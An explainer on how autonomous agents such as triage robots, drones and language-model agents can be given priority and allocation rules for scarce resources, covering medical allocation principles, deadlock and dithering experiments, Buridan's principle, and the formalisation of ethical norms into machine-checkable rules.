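# Priority and Allocation Rules for Autonomous Agents Facing Scarce Resources

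## What does it mean for a machine to allocate by rule?

Priority and allocation rules for autonomous agents are instructions, fixed in advance, for deciding who gets a resource when there isn't enough for everyone. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. The resource can be a dose of medicine, a hospital bed, a stretch of airspace or a few minutes of a medic's time. Computer science provides the methods for writing these rules. Much of the argument about what they should contain comes from medical ethics, where people have debated for decades who should get a kidney or a ventilator.

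An allocation rule determines who receives a resource when there is not enough to meet every claim. A priority rule ranks claims or claimants. Most allocation rules contain a priority rule, though "divide the water equally" does not. A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, precise enough that engineers can build a system from it and test the system against it. "Help the neediest first" is too vague to be a specification. "Give the dose to the casualty with the lowest estimated chance of surviving without it; if two estimates are equal, draw lots" comes much closer. Drawing lots is a tie-break, a procedure for picking one option when the other rules do not. It guards against deadlock, in which an agent fails to commit and serves nobody. Choosing to rank casualties by need rather than by who would recover best is a value judgement, which is a judgement about what matters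 or who should come first that facts alone do not settle.

### Handing out and competing

A triage robot has no claim of its own to the resources it allocates. Triage means deciding who gets attention, treatment or rescue first when needs exceed the available time, staff or supplies. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of crisis technology, argues that every triage system contains assumptions about which signs indicate urgency and which risks are acceptable, so triage is never just technical sorting.

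The robots now in trials rank casualties, but people still choose whom to treat. In November 2026 a University of Maryland team called RoboScout won the final of a triage competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run for three years. Its drones and robot "dogs" find casualties and infer each one's evacuation priority, as Herschbach reported in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (2026). Tucker describes an earlier rehearsal in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (2026). The machines scanned a staged 13-vehicle pile-up for ten minutes, and coloured pins appeared on the medics' tablets: red for high need, yellow for lower need, black for dead. Two medics then split the pins between them and ran to help. A robot that carried the medicine and gave it out itself would also be choosing whom to treat.

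Two drones that want the same flight path at the same moment are claimants themselves. Air traffic engineers use the term strategic deconfliction for the planning before take-off that keeps them apart. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) defines a solution as a plan that gives each flight a route and an arrival time at every point along it, keeps each departure within its permitted window, and ensures that no two flights conflict. Several plans can meet those conditions but differ in which drone they delay. The safety requirement doesn't determine which plan is better, so choosing between them takes an allocation rule. Drone traffic management currently accepts flight plans first come, first served, and *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) points out that this favours operators who can get their plans to the shared service faster.

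Rules for competitors have to bind both sides, so they are partly a matter of law. While a triage robot can follow a rule that no other machine shares, a drone that gives way to crewed aircraft gains little safety if the pilot follows a different rule. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should, in some circumstances, give way to drones, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which has been under regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

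### Whose ethics does the machine follow?

A machine's rule can reflect a decision its designers made, or it can feed into reasoning the machine does when it decides. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, adopt Moor's classification. An implicitly ethical system makes ethical decisions because of its specification and design, without considering which action is right. An explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when deciding. A full moral agent can decide its own criteria for right and wrong, and most experts think no existing computer system does this to any meaningful extent.

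A robot programmed to give its dose wherever survival improves most is implicitly ethical. If engineers instead give it several ranked principles, and it compares the available actions against them each time, it is explicitly ethical. The second design is attractive because engineers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet in a disaster zone.

Dennis and Fisher say that the developer or deployer of an explicit design is still responsible for ensuring that its reasoning is ethical, since the system is not a full moral agent. The "weakly ethical" agents in Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2019) behave as an ethical person would, but they either follow rules that a designer chose or maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that a designer supplied. Explicit reasoning changes when the weighing happens, but the same people still choose the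 weights. Systems that learn ethical behaviour from data are a less clear case, since there may be no written rule to point to, and Dennis and Fisher expect them to be harder to verify.

### One dose, three casualties

A robot reaches three casualties, A, B and C, with a single dose of a drug. Suppose for now that its estimates are exact.

| Casualty | Survival without dose | Survival with dose | Gain in survival | Remaining years if they survive | Expected life-years gained |
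|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 30 | 12 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 50 | 15 |

The gain is the second column of probabilities minus the first. Multiplying it by the remaining years gives the expected life-years that the dose adds. Three rules lead to three different choices, none of which involves a factual mistake. A rule that maximizes the gain in survival picks A, one that treats the most urgent case first picks B, who will almost certainly die without the drug, and one that maximizes expected life-years picks C.

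The standard classification of such principles comes from medicine. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined whether each of eight principles was insufficient or flawed. A principle is insufficient if it leaves out a morally relevant consideration, though it can still be useful within a larger system. It is flawed if it includes an irrelevant one, which any system that uses the principle will then include too.

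**First come, first served** needs nothing from the table, only the order in which people arrive. Doctors who follow it need not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to a newcomer, and the American Thoracic Society has defended it for intensive care as a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues reply that the lottery is unfair in practice, because well-off people hear sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. In *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, Emanuel and Persad (2023) describe the same pattern with COVID-19 vaccines, when wealthier people had more success with online booking. Drone operators with fast connections have a similar advantage. For a triage robot, "first" would probably mean first detected, which would put a casualty lying in the open ahead of one under rubble.

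**A lottery** gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each. It is quick and hard to corrupt, needs little knowledge of the recipients, and expresses the thought that each has an equal claim. But it saves fewer people on average than giving the dose to A. The expected number of survivors is 0.95 with no dose, 1.35 with a lottery and 1.45 if A gets the dose. The objection gets stronger as the differences in benefit grow. Persad and colleagues think it inappropriate to choose at random between someone who can gain 40 years and someone who can gain four months. They call the lottery insufficient but not flawed, and keep it for choices between roughly equal candidates. In its ethics code, the American Medical Association (AMA) similarly advises using an objective, flexible and transparent mechanism when patients do not differ substantially.

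**Greatest urgency**, or sickest first, appeals to the widespread feeling that one must rescue whoever is about to die. It can also be practical, because healthier people may recover unaided or be saved by a later delivery. If more doses are an hour away, treating B now could be the best way to save all three. Persad and colleagues nevertheless call the principle inherently flawed where scarcity persists. Because it ranks people by how sick they are now, it passes over a person with a progressive liver disease who may be worse off later, when no liver is available. It also takes no account of what treatment achieves, so B would still get the dose even if it raised B's chance only from 0.05 to 0.10. Finally, it rewards exaggeration, and some transplant centres have misrepresented their patients' condition to get organs.

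*Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that **greatest benefit** can mean saving the most lives or the most life-years, which is the choice between A and C. The case for counting lives does not depend on utilitarianism. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* cites Derek Parfit's argument that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person. Counting lives also avoids comparing one life with another. The case for counting life-years is that living longer is valuable. Persad and colleagues find both relevant but neither sufficient, and they leave it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead or three 70-year-olds with ten years each.

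Some health systems also weight the years by their quality, and this seemingly technical parameter can decide who gets the dose. Persad and colleagues report that the World Health Organization's measure at the time counted a year lived with blindness as roughly 0.6 of a healthy one. If C were blind, that weight would cut C's 15 expected years to 9, and the dose would go to B. Persad and colleagues object that people, not units of health, deserve equal treatment.

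**Priority to the worst off** depends on what "worst off" means. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* defines it as the patient at greatest risk of dying without treatment, which is the same as the urgency rule and selects B. Persad and colleagues consider the whole life, so the worst off are those who would die having lived the fewest years, and this supports giving priority to the young. The table lists years remaining but not age. If C has the most years left because C is the youngest, this version selects C. Applied strictly, it would put infants before everyone, which Persad and colleagues reject because a 20-year-old has unfinished projects and a developed personality that an infant lacks. Emanuel and Persad's later account shifts the emphasis to unfair disadvantage, such as poverty or exclusion from opportunity, which a robot's cameras and radar do not measure.

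**Usefulness to others** can be future or past. Instrumental value favours people who will help others if they survive, while reciprocity favours people who have already taken on burdens. Let C be a medic who, once treated, would save one other casualty on average. The gain from treating C is then 0.60 lives, compared with 0.50 for A. Defenders say the priority exists for the sake of the medic's future patients and does not rate the medic's life higher. The danger is that allocators may start judging people's worth. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and drew criticism for favouring parents and churchgoers. The AMA rules out social worth altogether. Persad and colleagues accept instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and reciprocity only for irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices.

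Telling the robot to go by medical need does not avoid these problems. The AMA bases allocation on criteria relating to need, but they include urgency, likelihood of benefit and duration of benefit, which favour different people in the example. Emanuel and Persad call appeals to need uninformative, because every candidate is in need. The 2009 paper had already denied that any medical criteria for allocation are value-free.

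The complete lives system, proposed by Persad and colleagues, combines youngest-first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lottery, and adds instrumental value in public health emergencies. It gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chances. Persad and colleagues say that it "is not an algorithm, but a framework". Emanuel and Persad's 2023 framework has five values: maximising benefit and preventing harm, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity and instrumental value. They want policymakers to turn these into priority tiers and implement them faithfully. They regard the values as settled, although other ethicists dispute several of the earlier paper's verdicts, and they let the weights vary with context. A committee can work with that, but a robot holding one dose cannot, because saving the most lives favours A, life-years favour C, and neither framework fixes their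 relative weights.

Even a complete rule would have to run on poor data. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, tested robots on 20 casualties in an earlier round of the DARPA competition. They took rules of thumb from three emergency-medicine experts, such as that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, and turned them into probabilities, which let the system fill in signs that its sensors had missed. The share of signs it got right, out of nine per casualty, rose from 14% to 53%, which still left nearly half wrong or missing. The robots never found one of the casualties, and no allocation rule could have helped that person. Turning signs such as bleeding and alertness into chances of survival would add more error. In the example, if the robot put A's chance of survival with the dose at 0.65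 instead of 0.80, A's gain would fall to 0.35, and the greatest-gain rule would send the dose to B.

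## Why do agents get stuck, and does a rule free them?

In the single-dose example, one bad estimate sent the drug to B instead of A, but it still led to a decision. A moving robot revises its estimates several times a second. If each revision changes which casualty ranks first, the robot may set off towards one, turn back for the other and reach neither in time. This is dithering, the form deadlock takes when there is only one agent. A robotics team in Bristol produced this behaviour by accident.

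### A robot between two rescues

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each available action would affect the robot and others nearby. They called the robot A, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Other robots stood in for humans. The arena contained a virtual hole 60 cm square, which only A could detect.

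The engine scores danger from 0 (safe) through 4 (a low-speed collision) to 10 (a fall into the hole). In one example, a human is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options. If the robot turns left or stands still, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it drives straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, both score 4, because it bumps into the human before she falls. The robot then chooses by an if-then rule. If the human is equally safe whatever it does, it chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, so here it turns right.

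The working version compared about 30 possible destinations every half second, simulating ten seconds ahead for each. It scored them by adding a pull towards A's goal to a stronger pull towards any stand-in human in predicted danger. Alone in the arena, A avoided the hole every time. The team then added one stand-in human, H, heading for the hole. In every run, A cut across H's path, and H's collision avoidance turned H away.

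The team then added a second stand-in, H2. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, both pointing at it. Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), reports that in 33 runs A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. A had time to save one even in the runs where it saved neither. The videos showed A starting towards one stand-in, detecting the other almost at once, and turning. In one failed run the engine found both in danger after 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A had missed its chance to save either.

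The engine started afresh from the current positions every half second and kept no record of its last choice. The simulator assumed, not quite correctly, that H would travel in a straight line at constant speed, and each fresh start let A correct the error as it got closer. This design made single rescues very reliable, but it also left A with no memory of a rescue already under way. Many of A's successes with two stand-ins were luck, because small differences in where and when the robots started sometimes made the engine flag one danger before the other, and A went to that one.

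Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule such as "H first", but decided against it because it "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". Robohub reports that they also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. The following year, in the slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), they considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but concluded that this move "from indecision to uni-decision" would be just as bad.

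That seems too harsh. A had time for one rescue, so sticking to its first choice would probably have saved a stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs. It need not have prevented the double rescues either, provided the commitment lapsed once the first stand-in was safe. But it wouldn't have given A a reason to choose H over H2.

A later simulation of the same problem showed that leaving the choice out of the program did not guarantee equal treatment. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the two-human case on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, and found that human 1 never fell in, while human 2 fell in with a probability of about 0.72.

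The program ranked humans ahead of robots but did not rank the two humans. However, the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and whenever both humans then needed help, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. This detail of route planning in effect gave human 1 priority. Dennis and colleagues point out that a random choice among the safe squares equally far from the hole would have changed the outcome. The grid was much cruder than the arena, so we can't infer anything about real robots from the 0.72, but the same thing could happen in any program that has to choose a move before it has information about who needs help.

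### Replanning without commitment

The Bristol robot had a fault that can affect any planner. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) catalogues ways a robot moving around a grid can fail to get anywhere. Most of them involve three conditions: nearly tied plans, frequent replanning without commitment, and either a limited view or weights that drift with the robot's internal state. When two routes score almost the same, a rounding error or a slightly lower battery can reverse their ranking. The robot's first step then alternates between left and right, although nothing outside the robot has changed.

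A robot can also stop moving while it keeps planning. If the program applies a small penalty for committing to a route, waiting one more cycle can score slightly better than taking either route. The scores are the same on the next cycle, so the robot waits again.

Howard gives an example of a robot stuck in a loop. The robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" score. It stands on a cell that scores 0.1, whose neighbours score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to the 0.3 cell. The other neighbours there score 0.4, so it goes back to the 0.1 cell and repeats the two moves for ever. Adding a penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the last move would break the loop, because the 0.1 cell would then score more than 0.4.

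His general remedies are to commit to a plan for a short period and to require a margin before switching. Suppose a dose would truly raise two casualties' chances of survival by 0.50 and 0.48, and each reading of those gains can be off by up to 0.03. The casualty with the higher reading can then change every half second. If the robot switches only when the other casualty leads by more than 0.05, a robot heading for the first casualty will keep going, because the second can never lead by more than 0.04 (0.51 against 0.47). A robot that started towards the second may switch once and will then stay with the first. The robot will still change course if the first casualty's true gain falls to 0.20.

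Howard built each case to illustrate a particular fault, so his cases explain the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. He also argues that such patches leave deeper faults in place, like a learned aversion that makes a robot take a long detour to avoid a safe route. The Bristol trial does give a frequency, 14 failures in 33, but the team deliberately set up the tie.

### Five philosophers and five forks

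When several agents need the same resources, firm commitment can cause deadlock. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965 and Tony Hoare put into its current form, according to Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers*. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both the left and right forks, and nobody puts a fork down before eating.

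As a James Madison University textbook explains, if all five philosophers reach for the left fork at the same moment, each gets one and no fork is left over. Each then waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. Every philosopher has decided on a sensible plan but has carried out only half of it.

The five philosophers each took a different fork, so a rule about who wins a disputed fork would not have helped. They needed a rule about the order in which each of them picks up forks. Suppose the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and everyone takes the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 then has to start with fork 1. If a neighbour already has it, that philosopher waits empty-handed and fork 5 stays on the table. The philosopher between forks 4 and 5 can then pick it up after taking fork 4, and eat.

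In general, a philosopher who follows this rule and holds one fork can only be waiting for a higher-numbered one. If philosophers were waiting in a circle, each for a fork that the next one holds, the fork numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the first number. That is impossible, so the circle cannot form.

Course notes from Indiana University describe another rule that works: letting only four philosophers compete for the five forks, which ensures that at least one of them gets a pair. Under both rules, somebody can always eat, but a claimant may still never be served, which is a separate fault called starvation.

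### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models as the philosophers in the dining philosophers problem. On each turn, a model reads whether its two forks are free and how many meals it has had, then grabs the left fork, grabs the right fork, releases its forks or waits. The standard prompt names the problem, explains deadlock and includes an instruction to avoid it. In the simultaneous version, all the agents act at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the program gives it to the lower-numbered agent.

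A run lasts up to 30 timesteps. It counts as a deadlock if every fork is in use and nobody has two, or if time runs out before everyone has eaten a target number of meals. The figures therefore mix true circular waiting with slow service. For comparison, the experiment included agents that chose legal actions at random. These are the results for five philosophers acting simultaneously, without messages:

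| Agent | Runs | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |

Every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although 20 runs are too few to distinguish GPT-5.2 from random choice because their intervals overlap. The models probably deadlock more because agents given the same prompt in the same situation tend to do the same thing at the same time. Random agents rarely do, and they sometimes drop a fork that a neighbour needs. Despite deadlocking more often, GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each served around 0.45 meals per timestep, about 50% more than the random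 agents.

When agents act in turn, they can't grab resources simultaneously, and this brought deadlock to zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random agents. Claude still failed in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%. The logs of those failures contain few circular waits. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and its failed runs mostly ended when time ran out. This pattern is closer to the paralysis of Howard's planner than to the circular waiting of Dijkstra's dining philosophers.

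Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most, and changed its circumstances:

| Change to the simultaneous game | Runs | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |
| Prompt omits the goal | 20 | 100.0% | 83.9–100.0% | 0.000 |
| Memory of five past timesteps | 20 | 90.0% | 69.9–97.2% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.141 |
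| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.585 |
| Symmetry-breaking prompt | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.275 |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% | 1.111 |

The ordering rule in this experiment has even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left first, which differs slightly from numbering the forks. All five can get stuck with one fork each only if they all hold the fork on the same side, and the rule prevents that. The symmetry-breaking prompt tells agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing a fork immediately.

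Seeing no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. This uncertainty matters less for the ordering rule, because a circular wait is logically impossible if every agent obeys it, and in the experiment Gemini did obey. Random timing and messages have no such proof, so for them 20 runs can't rule out a rate as high as 16%.

One round of messages made no detectable difference to Gemini. Llama's rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, though the intervals overlap. With one round, all the agents send their messages at once and then act, so none can respond to what a neighbour has announced. With three rounds, they can revise their plans before acting. Gemini's agents then did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was enough to free them. Three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model.

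The ordering rule produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition but also the least even distribution in the whole experiment, scoring 0.409 on a fairness scale where 1 means equal shares. A high score does not necessarily mean a good outcome, as the prompt that omitted the goal scored 1 only because nobody ate.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates. Their evidence is strong for Gemini, but they ran most of the variations on Gemini alone. Under the unchanged protocol, GPT-5.2's interval ends at 46.9% and Gemini's begins at 74.4%, so the choice of model also mattered. Developers have since replaced all five models with newer ones.

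### Can any device promise to decide in time?

The ordering rule prevents one kind of deadlock with certainty. But Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee a choice before a deadline when the choice depends on a continuous quantity such as distance, so there may be no rule that guarantees the Bristol robot will choose between H and H2 in time.

The name comes from Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is the donkey's position at time *t* if it starts at *x*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that a physical system behaves continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in the position at time *t*. *A*ₜ(*x*) must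 then take every value between 0 and 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. So for any *t*, even one long enough for the donkey to starve, there are starting points from which it has reached neither bale.

Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, prove a more general version. The possible inputs form a connected set, meaning one can move between any two without a jump, so a continuous device must produce a connected set of outputs. But the outputs that show a decision by a given deadline fall into separate groups, such as "left" and "right", with a gap between them. Some inputs must therefore produce an output in the gap, where the device has not decided by the deadline. The proof depends on continuity, which follows from fairly natural assumptions if ordinary differential equations describe the device. They know of no equally general result for partial differential equations.

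Lamport argues that a tie-break, such as tossing a coin when the robot cannot decide, does not solve the problem, because the robot must then decide whether it can decide. If it tosses a coin whenever two gains differ by less than 0.01, it can get stuck at a difference of 0.01 instead of zero. Random vibration does not help either. It prevents anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but it can also happen to keep a falling ball up, so noise changes which starting points leave an agent stuck without removing them all.

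Deciding in advance keeps an agent from getting stuck because it removes the decision. A driver who always lets the train pass will never hesitate on the crossing, but will also wait when the train is an hour away. The rule "Always save H first" spares the robot from comparing distances, but the robot still has to work out which of the two is H. Lamport suspects that recognising an object is itself a discrete choice from continuous input.

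Sometimes making indecision harmless helps more. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop in front of it and take as long as necessary to choose a side. A drone that can hover has the same option, but a robot racing to a casualty does not.

The guarantee seldom matters in practice, because the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If each extra nanosecond cuts that chance by a factor of ten, six more nanoseconds cut it by a million. Computer engineers learned this from processors, which have to decide whether an outside device has signalled. If the signal arrives at the wrong moment, a wire meant to carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks some early systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers solved the problem by giving the circuit a little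 longer to settle. First come, first served depends on the same kind of circuit when two drone operators file their plans at almost the same instant.

Once a measurement is stored as digits, the difficulty is over, because the voltages in memory fall into two clearly separated ranges. A processor can carry out "if the two estimates are equal, draw lots" in a fixed time. So Lamport's principle does not explain the 14 failures in Bristol. The consequence engine produced an answer every half second, but the answers kept changing, and that caused the failures. The principle still applies to the robot as a whole. If it has to be at one of two places by a deadline, some starting conditions will leave it in between, but a good rule can make those conditions so rare that nobody ever sees one.

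### What a coin toss can do

The Bristol robot lacked commitment to a choice. A single coin toss would have ended its dithering as well as any ranking of H over H2, if the robot had stuck to the result. Tossing again at every update would not have helped. In the failed run described above, A had about five seconds between detecting the danger and missing its chance, which is time for ten updates, and the probability that ten fair tosses all agree is 1 in 512.

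The philosophers already had commitment but lacked asymmetry, a difference that would stop them from all doing the same thing. Coin tosses can also supply asymmetry, but if each of the five separately tosses once to decide which side to reach for first, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five get the same result and can still deadlock. A single public draw that numbers the forks avoids this risk, because the proof works for any numbering that everyone shares.

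A rule can end a deadlock without being a good rule about who should come first. "H before H2" would have stopped the robot's dithering, but so would "H2 before H" or a coin toss. The ethical debate begins when someone defends one of these rules over the others, and that defense needs a reason other than that the rule got the robot moving.

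## How is an ethical principle turned into a rule a machine can follow?

A reason for treating one casualty before another usually starts as a principle, such as "help those in greatest need" or "respect people's wishes". A robot can't act on either until someone has decided what counts as need and how the robot would detect a wish. In 2022 Beverley Townsend, of York Law School, and her colleagues published a method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules a machine can follow. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances and do not set its overall goals.

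The team's example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It can see, hear, speak, move clothes, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. The user wears a smartwatch that takes biometric readings and detects falls.

### One rule, from principle to text

**Identify the principles.** The team starts from the seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which include justice and avoiding harm, and adds principles from law, professional codes and culture. It deliberately leaves them unranked. For the dressing robot, it selects doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

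**Principles must map to what the robot can sense and do.** No sensor detects autonomy, so users, carers, lawyers and engineers agree on a concrete proxy for it. One proxy is that the user can give instructions. The robot has speech recognition and can move the curtains, so the group can write a first draft of a rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the robot lacked speech recognition, the engineers would have to add it or the group would have to drop the rule.

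The group then **identifies concerns** by asking whom the draft could hurt. The draft threatens privacy because a half-dressed user might be visible from the street. The sensors can also raise concerns, since software that reads emotions may create a legal duty to tell the user about it.

The group then resolves the conflict between obeying the user and protecting the user's privacy. It decides that privacy matters more in this setting and writes that decision as a defeater, a condition under which the rule's normal conclusion no longer holds. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

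**Refine the rule.** The group records whether the new rule helps or harms each principle, and how severely, then looks for new concerns. Refusing the request could badly upset the user. The group rates this harm as severe and adds a second defeater. Under the finished rule, the machine opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

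At night with the lights off, nobody can see in, so the group could add another defeater. Each defeater settles a conflict between principles for one situation, so the group never has to decide whether privacy outranks autonomy in general.

A rule can fail when its proxy for an ethical principle doesn't fit every case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that must call emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. The rule uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for the people who need it most. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must therefore be able to detect responsiveness, for example by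 asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

### When, then, unless

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a formal language for these rules. Each specification begins with a list of what the robot can detect and do. An event, such as a user's request or an alarm, happens at a particular moment. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time, and it can be true or false, a number, or a step on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. A constant is a fixed setting, such as a deadline.

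The rules come next. "When" introduces the trigger, which is an event and sometimes a condition on measures. "Then" introduces the response, "within" sets its time limit, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the robot misses that limit. This is a rule for a firefighting drone:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

The alarm warns bystanders that the drone is filming. A response can also prohibit an action, such as flying home within five minutes after the alarm sounds. Prohibitions need a time limit, because without one the first alarm would stop the drone from ever going home.

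"Unless" introduces a defeater, a condition that cancels the rule's response and may replace it with another. The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to nested if-then-else statements, because they found rules with several defeaters easier to read. But readers can disagree about what a chain of defeaters means. Another version of the drone's rule requires an alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case the drone goes home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing.

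Suppose nobody is nearby and it is 40°C. Getir Yaman and colleagues test the last defeater first, so the drone doesn't have to do anything. If the temperature clause is instead read only as an exception to the clause about people, it doesn't apply, and the drone must sound the alarm. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule, because its first and last clauses both require opening the curtains.

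### From "unless" to logic

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate the rules into propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". They first work out what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means only that she attends if she is not in Rome. It also seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add "though she may join remotely" without contradiction.

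"*P* unless *Q*" therefore means "if not *Q*, then *P*". Adding "in which case *R*" adds "if *Q*, then *R*". Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be an obligation to open the curtains, *n* an obligation not to, and *s* an obligation to explain. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the curtain rule becomes:

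(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

The robot fills in *a*, *d* and *h* from its sensors, and a standard reasoning program works out the obligations. If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, *n* and *s* follow, but *o* does not.

This translation treats each defeater as an exception to the one before, although Troquard and colleagues note that the other grouping allows a similar analysis. Each part of the formula repeats the earlier conditions, so the formula grows with the square of the rule's length. Two defeaters produce eight conditions, as above, and ten produce 76.

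Reasoning with many rules can take much more computation. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for such problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Thirty unknown facts, for example, have about a billion possible combinations. The problem becomes tractable if every condition is a negative statement and every response a positive one, but even the curtain rule doesn't meet that restriction, because "the user asks" is a positive condition.

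A robot that has a reading for every condition should seldom be slowed by the worst case, since it can check each rule to see which clause applies. Worst-case computing time matters more to designers who want to know whether their rules could ever clash, which automated checkers test for.

Propositional logic also doesn't represent time, so it cannot express "within 2 seconds". *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a richer logic that can describe events at different times. The translation into logic can also contain mistakes. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) encoded the same rule language for another solver and found a few bugs in the existing translation that could have made its results wrong.

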